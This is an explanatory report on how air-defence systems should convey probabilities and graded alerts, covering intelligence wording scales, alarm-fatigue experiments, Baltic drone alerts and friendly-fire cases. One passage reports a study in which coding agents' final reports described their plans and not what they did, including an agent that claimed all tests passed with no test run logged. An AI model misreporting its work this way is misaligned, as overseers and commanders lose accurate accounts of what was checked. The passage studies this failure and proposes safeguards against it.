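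Professionals did considerably better, but they still often departed from the official scales. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well various probabilities fitted each of eight phrases, and built a scale from their answers. Of the judgements made by 27 British analysts, 79% agreed with the new scale, 56% with the scale that British Defence Intelligence used at the time, and 53% with the American one. For most phrases, the British analysts were closer to the American scale than to their own.

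The Canadians had particular trouble with phrases for low probabilities. On average, they thought 23% was the best match for "remote chance", and they treated the phrase as practically interchangeable with "very unlikely". Their answers varied widely, so a few very high ones may have raised the average. But most intruder alarms have a low probability of being real, so a system that reported them in words would often use phrases that don't distinguish 2% from 20%.

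The British government says that research informed its current scale. But when a scale is revised, readers of old reports need to know which scale the author used. "Realistic possibility" covered 25% to 50% on the older Defence Intelligence scale and now starts at 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend giving the word and the number together, as in "very likely (90% to 95%)". Software can do this automatically every time, whereas people tend not to bother. One analyst writes in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the ICD 203 framework.

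### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable something is, and confidence is how good the evidence for that judgement is. Suppose a system estimates that two tracks each have a 30% chance of being a drone. The first estimate uses data from three kinds of working sensor, while the second comes from one radar that nobody has checked since a storm. The likelihood is the same, but a commander should have much less confidence in the second estimate.

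ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. A hurried reader of "We assess with high confidence that a drone attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "drone attack". NORAD's "high confidence" in 1979 could have been misread in a similar way.

Analysts also confuse likelihood with confidence. A paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers, reviewed the problem using information up to April 2019. After complaints from senior readers, Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered in 2013 that material for the president's daily briefing state the two separately. Five years later, agencies were still issuing new guidance and disagreed about what confidence should measure. Most products seemed to default to "moderate" confidence.

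The paper invents two examples to show how likelihood and confidence combine. "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", with moderate confidence, is plausible. "Almost certainly", with low confidence, is nonsensical, because weak evidence can't support near-certainty. This reasoning holds for invasions but not for radar tracks, where the probability depends mostly on the base rate. If one track in 10,000 is an intruder, an operator can be almost certain that a faint, poorly measured track is harmless while knowing almost nothing about that particular object.

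Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* proposes splitting confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people could disagree about the probability, and how much new information could change it. In their experiments, each part had its own effect on how national security officials evaluated decisions, and people with little experience of making such estimates could tell the parts apart. Only the last part gives a commander a reason to wait. If microphones could confirm or weaken a 30% estimate within two minutes, for example, it makes sense to hold fire until then. A report that lists sensor health, the assumed base rate and the observation that would settle the matter already covers all three parts, and adding "moderate confidence" would only confuse the reader. According to the UK government, Britain still rates confidence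 but does so in a separate framework.

### Do numbers make officials readier to act?

Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* reports that in the 1970s Samuel Wilson, director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. In 1976 the agency experimented with percentages for probability and letters for confidence in the sources, then dropped the idea. By 2015 its guidance ruled out percentages for likelihood.

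Opponents of percentages fear that a number makes a guess look scientific and so encourages leaders to take risks. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on officials, mostly American military officers, and on members of the public. Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to a foreign security force. Some saw the probabilities in words and others in percentages. They then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting for more information.

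| Participants | Scenarios | Change in support for acting with percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials at the National War College | All three | −0.10 (consistent with chance) |
| 199 officials at Air University | Hostage rescue | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public | All three | −0.45 |

Percentages made two of the groups more cautious and made none of them more willing to act. The Air University officials' support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

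It is less clear why. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether people considered the risks more carefully or just distrusted decisions based on numbers. The conversion from words to numbers may also have contributed. In the hostage scenario, "unlikely" harm to civilians became a 35% chance, but an earlier review the researchers cite found that people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. By the same review, "likely" and "very likely" together implied a 59% chance of bringing the hostages back, while the percentages in the scenario gave 52%. So officials who saw numbers may have opposed the rescue because it sounded worse. That would still be a good argument for numbers, since it would mean that the words had made the plan sound safer than intended.

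More caution isn't always better. An official who waits for more information about a real drone may wait until it has hit something.

Numbers had a drawback when people made the estimates themselves. In a second experiment, participants judged how likely statements about world affairs were to be true, again using words or percentages. Percentages were less accurate on the Brier score, by 14% among officials and 11% among the public, because people who used them gave more extreme answers. The size of the gap depended on how the researchers converted words into numbers, but it did not disappear. Most of it came from the least accurate participants, and there was no reliable difference among the more accurate half.

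Training can probably help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their probability judgements. Engineers can correct a classifier's overconfident scores before anyone sees them, so overconfidence is mainly a problem in judgements that people make, such as why somebody sent a drone.

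### False precision, ranges and frequencies

A 2007 US intelligence estimate used words on the grounds that exact numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". That is a fair objection to "29.9%", which suggests knowledge that nobody has. Rounding to 30% removes the decimal, but the more serious problem remains that the figure depends on an uncertain base rate. In the earlier example, the 30% rose to 81% when the base rate was ten times higher and fell to about 4% when it was ten times lower.

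An accurate range would then be "4% to 81%", but commanders can cite whichever end supports what they already want to do, whether that is to fire or to wait. The range also doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from disagreement between analysts, sensor errors or doubt about the base rate. Vaguer wording would not make the base rate any better known. It is more useful to attach each figure to its assumption: 30% on a normal night, 81% if intrusions have become ten times as common. The commander may know which assumption applies.

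Frequencies make the comparison group explicit. "Of 100 tracks that both sensors flagged, about 30 were drones" reminds the reader that the other 70 were not, and anyone can check it against the records. Psychologists, notably Gerd Gigerenzer, have found that people solve base-rate problems more often when they get counts instead of percentages. The benefit may be smaller for an operator who receives the finished probability and doesn't have to solve the problem. Frequencies also take longer to read, and they mislead if the new object is unlike the recorded ones. It therefore makes sense to open an urgent report with a percentage and give the frequency behind it in the full version and in training.

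People can also misread numbers. Ho and colleagues note that a reader may take a figure to mean "at least", "at most", "about" or "exactly". But the reader can still compare the figure with a threshold.

### Flight 655

A screen shows more than a probability, and the rest of it can mislead even when all the data are correct. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, about seven minutes earlier on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Members of the crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending and speeding up, but the ship's computers recorded a steady climb and a civilian transponder code.

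The Navy's investigation found that the equipment had worked, and blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack, although one officer had told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial. But the display made the error easier to make and harder to notice. The large screens showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude. To tell whether it was climbing during a gun battle, somebody had to read the altitude from a small separate screen, remember it and compare it with the next reading. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended putting altitude on the large screens.

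A later hypothesis is that the ship's system had renumbered the airliner's track and that the old number had passed to an American aircraft descending far away. Anyone who typed in the old number would have seen that aircraft's altitude, so the crew may have reported accurate data about the wrong aircraft.

### Evidence for and against

The disaster led the Navy to set up a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers built a prototype display for a ship's captain and the officer who directs the ship's weapons. One panel plotted a track's height and distance over time, so a climb appeared as a rising line. Another listed the evidence for and against a possible identity, and the assumptions needed to explain away the evidence against it.

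For flight 655, such a panel might have looked like this:

| Supports an attacking fighter | Contradicts it |
|---|---|
| Took off from an airfield with military aircraft | Climbing steadily |
| Heading towards the ship | Civilian transponder code |
| No answer to radio warnings | On a commercial air route |

To keep believing that he faced an attack, the captain would have had to assume that a fighter was climbing away from its attack height, imitating an airliner's code and following an airliner's route. Those assumptions are hard to accept when a screen shows them together.

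In simulated encounters, experienced naval officers worked with and without the prototype. The programme's researchers reported that with it, officers identified more of the important contacts early, needed fewer conversations to clarify the situation and took more of the defensive actions the threats called for. The results are encouraging, but the researchers tested several panels together, so the results don't show how much the list of evidence contributed. Taking more of the right defensive actions also doesn't show that officers would be better at holding fire against an airliner, which is a different skill.

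People reading a list of evidence may count the entries instead of weighing them, so three entries on each side look balanced even when their strengths differ. A steady climb is strong evidence against an attack, for example, but radio silence is weak evidence for one, because airline pilots may not be listening to the frequency or may not realise that the warning is meant for them. Designers could order the entries by strength, or show how many times as likely each observation is from a hostile object as from a non-hostile one. They should also group entries with a common source, so that three facts from one radar don't look like three independent pieces of evidence.

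### Telling people how accurate an aid is

Telling people more about a detection aid can make their decisions worse. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024), about 640 people without medical training looked for cancers in 200 breast X-rays, 12 of which contained one. Most participants had an aid that drew red boxes around suspicious areas. The aid marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, depending on the group, and only half the groups with an aid knew the percentage.

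People who knew what percentage of cancers the aid found raised more false alarms when that figure was 33% or 67%, but not when it was 83%. Knowing the figure did not reduce misses at any of the three levels.

The participants learned only the aid's hit rate, so the experiment doesn't show that operators should know less about their equipment. The hit rate doesn't cover false alarms, and in every group the aid also drew boxes on 47 of the 188 healthy images. With the best aid, 10 of 58 boxes marked a cancer, a predictive value of 17%. With the worst, 4 of 55 did, or 7%. Someone who hears that the aid "will highlight the cancer 83% of the time" may well think that a box is 83% likely to be right, which is the base-rate fallacy again. The experiment didn't test how people would have responded if they had known that five boxes in six were wrong.

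The result also looks weaker when compared with people who had no aid. People who knew the aid's hit rate did not raise reliably more false alarms than people working alone. Those who had the worst aid and did not know its hit rate raised fewer, perhaps because they learned from experience to distrust the boxes. Telling people the hit rate seems to have removed that advantage.

Kunar and colleagues tested adults recruited online, not naval officers, and gave them a general statement about the aid instead of evidence about each image, so their result doesn't contradict the TADMUS findings. It does suggest that a screen should not display "detector accuracy: 95%" beside a track. The radar in the earlier example has that hit rate, but the chance of a real intruder is still under 1%, and the screen should show that chance instead.

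### Summaries by language models

A language model can condense a log into a few sentences for a commander, and developers can mark the model's uncertainty about its text. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how detailed those marks should be. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no marks. The others saw either one uncertainty figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step in the argument, or red shading behind uncertain words.

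None of the marks reliably improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. Shading words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, although the shading was meant to encourage doubt. Marking each step made people check less. They followed a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without marks, and ran fewer web searches. Giving one figure for the whole answer did not reliably change agreement or checking, but it made people less sure of their own answers.

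The marks themselves may have been poor, because models often give high confidence to wrong answers and the study used GPT-4o mini, which is well behind current models. Word-level shading also shows how likely the model was to choose each word, which a commander doesn't need to know. A model that could equally well write "drone" or "UAV" would give either word a low probability even if the object were certainly a drone, and a model that always writes "drone" would give it a high one even if the object were probably a goose. The probability in a summary should come from the calibrated classifier.

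Uncertainty marks can't show what a model has left out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the final reports of coding agents (language models that edit files and run commands) with logs of their actions. Across 5,115 sessions, a report mentioned on average about one action in eleven. Such omission is partly unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims.

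When agents followed their plans, their reports matched the log. More worryingly, the further they departed from a plan, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of what they had done. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, but the log contained no test run. The software that matched claims to actions agreed poorly with a human checker and tended to give agents too much credit, so the reports may have covered even less than one action in eleven. All the sessions involved programming, and nobody has shown that agents summarising radar data behave the same way.

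The same error would be dangerous in an air-defence summary. Suppose an agent intends to check flight plans, weather balloons and nearby microphones, but can't connect to the flight-plan database and skips that check. If its summary reports every intended check as completed, the commander reads "no civilian flight matches" when the accurate entry is "civilian flights not checked".

Developers can prevent much of this by having ordinary software, instead of the model, fill in the critical parts of the summary. The software can copy the probability, the unchecked explanations and the live-or-test mark from the full report, and the model can write the sentences around them. The software can also reject any summary that describes a check as complete when the log has no result for it, and any headline that turns "unidentified object, drone 30%" into "drone".

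## Graded alerts and repeated false alarms

Careful wording achieves little if people have stopped responding to alerts. Psychologists distinguish two habits that people form around an alarm system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is refraining from action while it is silent. After many false alarms, people may comply slowly or not at all (the cry-wolf effect) but still rely on the system completely when it is silent. In the earlier border example, ignoring alarms and trusting silence would both fit people's experience, but nobody would respond to the one real intruder.

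### How response falls as false alarms rise

Manzey and colleagues summarise two experiments from 1995. Getty and colleagues found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were real, but slowly when only 25% were. Bliss and colleagues used alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were real, a habit called probability matching. Only about 10% followed a consistent rule, responding to all the alarms when most were real and none when few were.

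Probability matching is worse than a consistent rule. If 75% of alarms are real and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, a person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. A person who matches probabilities by answering a random 75% of alarms is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Unequal costs don't rescue the habit. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are real, *r* the share that a person answers, *F* the cost of acting needlessly and *M* the cost of a miss. The expected cost per alarm is:

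*r*(1 − *p*)*F* + (1 − *r*)*pM*

The average loss per alarm changes linearly with *r*, so no mixture can have a lower loss than the better of the two extremes. With the values used earlier for sending a jet (*F* = 1, *M* = 20) and alarms that are real 25% of the time, answering every alarm gives an average loss of 0.75 per alarm, answering none gives 5, and answering a quarter gives about 3.9.

Manzey and colleagues studied the habit in four experiments with 256 students, who ran a simulated chemical plant. The students did sums to order chemicals while an automatic system inspected about six containers a minute and showed a green light or a red alarm for each. They had five seconds to send the container for reworking or let it pass. In every group the system flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only the share of faulty containers, from about 5% to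 about 82%, so the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 10% to 90%. The students practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the system's true error figures.

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, those whose alarms were real 10% of the time answered about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were real 70% or 90% of the time answered nearly all. Many individuals were not probability matching, although the averages look as if they were. Of the 35 students whose alarms were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. A commander who learns that a radar room responds to half its alarms should therefore check each operator's response rate, because that average could come from every operator answering half the alarms or from some answering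 all and others none.

Ignoring unreliable alarms was sensible for these students, because a needless repair and a miss each lost them two points. It also left them more time for the sums, and they did better on them. Manzey and colleagues suspect that the students who answered only some alarms were reluctant to ignore a warning altogether.

False alarms did not reduce reliance on green lights. Students hardly ever reworked a container after a green light unless green lights were wrong more often than right. Some other studies have found that false alarms do reduce this reliance, so relying on green lights and responding to alarms may not be fully separate habits.

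### Checking an alarm, with and without other work

In the second experiment, 80 students could open an image that always showed whether the container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, students checked most of them and made the right decision on 98% of alarms. Students whose alarms were real 90% of the time often acted without checking and were right on only 87%. However, checking left less time for ordering. In the groups whose alarms were real half the time or less, students placed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

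The students were also more willing to risk acting needlessly than to risk a miss, although both errors carried the same penalty. Many accepted a 10% risk of acting needlessly when the predictive value was 90%, but when it was 10%, the students kept checking rather than accept the same risk of a miss.

In the third experiment, lengthening each check to about 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly. Adding a third task in the fourth experiment reduced it more. Students whose alarms were real 10% of the time now ignored most of them, and students whose alarms were real 70% of the time mostly acted on them without checking. Students also checked less often when a green light indicated no alarm. Where 93% of green lights were right, they checked about 9% of them, compared with about 40% in the second experiment.

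This suggests that quick access to the raw signal protects radar operators from the cry-wolf effect until they become too busy to use it, as they would during a raid with many drones or a night of heavy bird migration. Software could help by gathering the evidence for each alarm before the operator asks for it.

Where people can't check an alarm, Manzey and colleagues recommend binding instructions, such as the rule that airline pilots must follow their collision-avoidance system. They also suggest automating the response wherever more than half of the alarms are real, since people would comply anyway. That would be a bad rule for weapons, because in the earlier example firing over a city was justified only above 71%.

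### Splitting one alarm into several levels

A graded alert gives operators some of the information that a single alarm leaves out. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested this in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014) with 44 students in a similar simulated plant, who again had no way to check the alerts. Out of 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and each system raised 68 alerts. One group received a single red alarm. The other two groups received alerts sorted by likelihood, with messages that the molecular weight was "potentially too high", "probably too high" or "too high". The green light counts as one of a system's stages.

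| System | Alert | Number | Share real | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three stages | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four stages | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students with graded alerts answered 28 or 29 in total, compared with 38 for students with the single alarm, a difference that could be due to chance. But those with graded alerts answered every red one. Wrong decisions fell with three stages and fell again with four, because students made fewer needless repairs. Misses did not fall reliably.

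The table allows a rough estimate of both errors, on the assumption that students could not tell real alerts from false ones within a level:

| System | Needless repairs | Real alerts ignored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 22 | 13 | 35 |
| Three stages | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Four stages | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Misses may therefore have fallen a little with four stages, but groups of about 15 people are too small to establish this. The students would have made about 29 errors if they had ignored the single alarm altogether, fewer than they made by answering it some of the time.

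The fourth stage also did not improve the best achievable result. With either graded system, a student who responded only to red alerts would have made about 17 errors. Students with four stages came close to that figure, probably because an alert that is real 18% of the time is easier to dismiss than one that is real 29%.

In an earlier study that Wiczorek and colleagues describe, students responded to about 70% of alarms from a system with one alarm level. With a three-stage system, they responded to 99% of red alerts and 31% of yellow ones, or 47% overall. They ignored more alerts when the alerts were graded, but almost all of the ones they ignored were yellow, where ignoring them did the least harm. One proposed reason is that a yellow alert only indicates that something might be wrong, so people don't count it as an error when nothing is.

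That is reassuring only if ignoring a yellow alert is acceptable. If a miss were 20 times as bad as a needless response, as in the jet example, even an alert with an 18% chance of being real would be worth answering. The students with four stages ignored 33 of 34 such alerts, about six of which were real.

### More levels or a stricter threshold?

Wiczorek and colleagues noted that the students in their study might have treated yellow the same as green. If so, the four-stage system would have worked like a single alarm with a higher threshold.

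*Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) compared three-stage and four-stage systems with two single alarms, one with a low threshold and one with a high threshold. Only the four-stage system and the high-threshold alarm helped people tell real events from false ones better than the low-threshold alarm did. People also missed the fewest events with the high-threshold alarm, although the equipment itself missed more.

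The figures from 2014 show how that can happen. An alarm that sounded only for the red and amber cases would go off 34 times, and about 23 of those alarms (68%) would be real. It would stay silent for seven faulty containers, which would be the only misses if people answered every alarm. The low-threshold alarm stayed silent for only one faulty container, but students ignored about 13 real alarms, so they missed about 14 faulty containers in total.

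Zirk and colleagues therefore recommend a high-threshold alarm for people who have several tasks at once, and a four-stage alarm as a compromise where designers won't accept equipment that misses more. The choice is harder in air defence, because a high threshold reduces overall misses only if it leads people to answer many more of the alarms, and an operator who already checks every alarm against raw data has little room to improve.

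The experiments also differ from a radar room in ways that probably matter. The 2014 participants were students, and a wrong decision cost them four euro cents. They received about four alerts a minute, and nearly a third of the containers were faulty. An operator at the invented border receives about 100 alarms a day, and only one is real. That predictive value of about 1% is far below the lowest tested, 10%. An officer who fears missing an armed drone may respond to far more alarms than a student would, or may become numb after months of false alarms caused by geese. The experiments support designing alerts around predictive value and workload, but their percentages don't predict how professionals would respond.

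### Colour-coded alerts in Latvia and Lithuania

Residents alerted by phone are in much the same position as the students in the first experiment, because they have no radar screen to consult. In May 2026 Latvia was sending its residents one kind of alert. The Baltic Times' *Airspace threat in Latgale is over* (2026) reports that on 20 May the armed forces alerted four municipalities because an unidentified object was likely to enter Latvian airspace. They detected no foreign drones in Latvia that day. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *What to do upon receiving a cell broadcast notification* advised people to go indoors even for a "potential" threat.

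The alerts that week disrupted schools and led to exams being suspended, according to BB.LV's *Expert Warns That Residents May Stop Responding to Air Alerts* (2026). The expert, Rakstiņš, feared people would "get tired" of them. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, had also questioned how often the authorities sent alerts, as Via Baltica's *Latvia* notes. On 23 May the armed forces switched to two alert levels, yellow and orange (BB.LV's *Starting tomorrow, the population of Latvia will be warned about drone threats*, 2026).

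Lithuania had announced its own alert levels earlier, in September 2025. The interior minister said that a drone that might carry explosives would probably lead to a red alert, and one that the military judged harmless or unlikely to enter Lithuanian airspace would lead to a yellow one, according to LRT's *Lithuania to sound air raid sirens if strike drone enters airspace* (2025). By May 2026 the levels depended mainly on where the object was, according to the official explanation reproduced in Baltic News' *Understanding air alert warnings in Lithuania*. The table combines that explanation with LT72's *Welcome to Lithuania*, an official guide for visitors, and with Latvia's Cabinet of Ministers' *Guidelines for Action During an Early Warning Notification (Cell Broadcast)* (2026).

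| Country | Level | Meaning | What residents should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | Yellow | Possible threat to the country's airspace | Nothing yet; stay aware |
| Latvia | Orange | Detected threat in the country's airspace | Follow the message at once, for example by going indoors behind two walls |
| Lithuania | Yellow | No dangerous object in the country, but a threat is possible | Find the nearest safe place and be ready |
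| Lithuania | Red | Unidentified object in the country, or very likely to enter, that could be a threat | Go to a safe place or shelter immediately |
| Lithuania | Yellow after red | Red alert lowered, but no all-clear yet | Stay in the safe place or shelter |
| Lithuania | White | Threat over | Leave the shelter |

Latvia's yellow level fits the experimental results well. People are likely to ignore the lowest level, but little is lost if they do, because it requires no immediate action. Estonia's lower level is even more explicit, with the instruction "No need to shelter!" and advice to go to work and school as usual, according to Jõhvi municipality's *What to do in an air threat* (2026).

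The distinction can become unclear when others pass the alert on. Daily Baltic's *Latvia warns of airspace threat in Balvi as Ludza alert ends* (2026), a summary of a report by the broadcaster LSM, says that a yellow alert requires no immediate action. It then relays general advice that people in a threatened area should shelter behind two walls. A reader in Balvi could reasonably wonder which applied.

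Alert colours also differ between Lithuania and Latvia. Lithuania's order to take shelter is red, but Latvia's is orange, because Latvia reserves red for a state of emergency. A Lithuanian visiting Latvia might therefore think an orange alert is less serious than Lithuania's order to take shelter. Within Lithuania, yellow means "find a shelter" before a red alert and "stay in the shelter" after one, so someone who misses the red message could misread the yellow one. In both cases, the written instructions matter more than the colour, but LRT (2026) reports that Lithuania's phone messages during the May alerts were only in Lithuanian.

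None of the levels specifies how likely the object is to be a drone. The English version of Latvia's guidelines calls the orange threat "detected", while BB.LV's report of the military's announcement calls it "confirmed". A radar can detect a flock of birds, so "detected" is a much weaker claim than "confirmed".

Lithuanian officials have not always followed their published alert triggers. Under these triggers, an unidentified object that could be a threat should lead to a red alert once it is in the country. When a Ukrainian drone entered from Poland on 18 October 2026, the red alert came late because the military was assessing the situation, according to Daily Baltic's *Military assessment delayed Lithuania's air danger alerts* (2026). The drone crashed and damaged a moving car, but the person inside was unhurt. Daily Baltic's *Lithuania probes why drone alerts did not reach all residents*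 (2026) reports that only people in the north received warnings, which the defence minister called "unacceptable". The prime minister later described an exception for objects from friendly countries, but the public definition did not mention it.

The levels worked more as intended on the night of 10 November. Officials issued a yellow alert for Vilnius and Utena counties while they tracked three drones over Belarus, and ended it after none entered Lithuania. They then issued another yellow alert further south, raised it to red when a drone apparently crossed the border near Druskininkai, and extended it north as the drone flew across the country, according to Daily Baltic's *Drones trigger two air alerts in Lithuania as Latvia, Estonia warned* (2026).

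Polls suggest that more Lithuanians know how to respond to an alert. In a survey of 1,010 people for the Lithuanian Red Cross in August and September 2026, 70% knew at least partly what to do after a siren or official warning, up from 61% a year earlier. The share who knew exactly where their nearest shelter was rose from 25% to 33%, according to ELTA's *Tyrimas* ("Survey"). But in a July poll for LRT, that share was only 22% (Diena.lt's *Kiek daugiau nei penktadalis gyventojų žino, kur šalia jų namų yra artimiausia*).

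The polls measured knowledge rather than compliance. People may know where their shelter is and still not go, or they may go and find it unusable. A Vilnius resident who tried to take cover on 20 May said the shelter her app directed her to "was covered in cobwebs" (Euronews, 2026). One such visit might discourage a person from responding again as much as several false alarms would.

### A different action for each level

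Designers should start from the available actions and create an alert level only where someone should do something new. The cost rule then gives the probability at which each level begins. In the earlier example, sending a jet was worthwhile above 4.8% and firing over a city above 71%. If a needless check with another sensor costs 0.1, needlessly sending residents to shelter costs 5, and a miss still costs 20, then checking is worthwhile above about 0.5% and sending residents to shelter above about 20%.

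| Probability of a drone | Command post | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 4.8% | Check with a camera and against flight plans | No message |
| 4.8% to 20% | Send a jet | Yellow: carry on, but know where to shelter |
| 20% to 71% | Keep the jet on course to identify it | Red: take shelter now |
| Above 71% | Fire, if the other conditions for firing are met | Stay in shelter |

An alarm from the radar alone would lead only to a check. If the thermal camera also raised an alarm, bringing the probability to 30%, the command would send a jet and order people to shelter. It would fire only if the pilot then reported a drone.

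The table counts the hour residents spend in a basement after a needless alert, but not theweaker response to later alerts. At one intruder a day, the two sensors would agree nearly three times a day, so residents would receive almost three red alerts daily, and 70% of them would be false. In the alarm experiments, students who had equally unreliable alarms and no way to check them ignored many of the alarms. If officials valued this added harm at another 5, the threshold for a red alert would rise from 20% to 33%, and a contact with a 30% chance of being an intruder would lead only to a yellow alert.

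Waiting for the pilot would make red alerts much more trustworthy. The two sensors together catch 85.5% of intruders, and pilots recognise 90% of those, so red alerts would cover about 77% of intruders. If 95% of residents obeyed these rare and usually correct alerts, the average resident would be in shelter for about 73% of intrusions. If only half obeyed the earlier, less reliable alerts, the figure would be 43%. The earlier alerts would protect more people only if more than about 86% of residents obeyed them.

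That comparison assumes that the pilot arrives in time and can see the object. A drone 11 kilometres away, flying at 25 metres a second, reaches the city in just over seven minutes, and cloud may hide it from the pilot. A command could wait for identification while the object is far away. Once waiting longer would leave people too little time to reach shelter, it could order them to shelter at a lower probability. It should publish that rule in advance so that residents understand why birds cause some red alerts.

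One alert level can require different actions from different people. Latvia's guidelines let essential services keep working during an orange alert if their emergency plans provide for it and they see no direct threat. At outdoor events, staff should check escape routes during a yellow alert, and visitors should move to safe areas or disperse during an orange one, according to The Baltic Times' *Municipal leaders call for clear mechanism to deal with air threats*. Yellow alerts are therefore useful to event staff even though most residents can ignore them. If nobody acts differently at two neighbouring levels, designers should merge them.

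Residents might also respond better if they could check an alert, as the students in the second experiment could. Rakstiņš proposed apps with regularly updated information about the threat in each area. A map that showed a drone 80 kilometres away and moving off would let people judge the danger themselves, although it could also help an attacker follow the defenders' tracking. Such an app would have to handle the rush of users after an alert. LRT reports that Lithuania's emergency app failed under that kind of load in May.

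Software that sets alert levels automatically also needs a rule to keep the level from switching back and forth. A classifier's probability may move between 19% and 21% several times a minute, and with a single threshold at 20%, residents would be ordered to shelter and then released each time. Engineers usually prevent this with two thresholds, for example by raising the alert at 20% and lowering it only below 10%. The gap keeps some people in shelters longer than necessary, so a command should base its size on records of how much the probability fluctuates for ordinary tracks.

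## Operators who trust the system too much or too little

An operator who responds to every alarm can still fail by accepting a wrong classification or rejecting a right one. Trust in a system is appropriate when the operator follows it where it is right and overrules it where it is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, sort the possible outcomes into four:

| | System is right | System is wrong |
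|---|---|---|
| **Operator follows it** | Correct use | Automation bias |
| **Operator overrules it** | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

Strictly, automation bias means following a system's advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. An operator who follows bad advice with no other evidence available is not showing this bias. The table omits a second form, in which operators overlook a danger because the system raised no alarm.

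Measuring appropriate trust requires both the share of right advice that an operator follows and the share of wrong advice that the operator overrules. Suppose a system recommends firing 100 times and is right 90 times. One operator always agrees, and so decides correctly 90 times. Another overrules half of the wrong recommendations but also a tenth of the right ones, and so decides correctly 86 times. The first operator makes more correct decisions, but under the earlier penalties for firing over a city, 50 for a needless shot and 20 for a miss, the first operator's mistakes total 500 and the second's total 430.

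Anyone measuring these rates also needs a record of what operators thought before they saw the advice. Without that record, an operator who already agreed with the advice looks the same as one who gave in to it.

A report of "drone 30%" can't be right or wrong about a single object. A commander who sends a jet because a 30% chance justifies it has trusted the report appropriately, even if the jet finds geese. Evaluators should measure trust in probabilities by whether people act when the figure is above their threshold and hold back when it is below.

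Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than observing how they use its advice, but a poor substitute. Kahn and colleagues gave the same identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and to 702 young members of the public. The two groups reported almost equal trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the public followed wrong AI advice more than twice as often as the cadets did.

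*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) found a similar mismatch among 80 students who worked with an alarm system. Telling students after each decision whether they had been right made them follow the system more, but did not reliably change how much they said they trusted it. Trust ratings from before the main task predicted how far students relied on the system's all-clear signals, but only weakly, with a correlation of 0.31 that accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The ratings did not predict how students responded to alarms.

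### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles, but could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. A Patriot's computers classify each object, and the control station shows the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

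On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

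The British board of inquiry found that the crew lacked almost everything that could have contradicted the screen:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not show up in the cockpit.
- Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.
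- The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.

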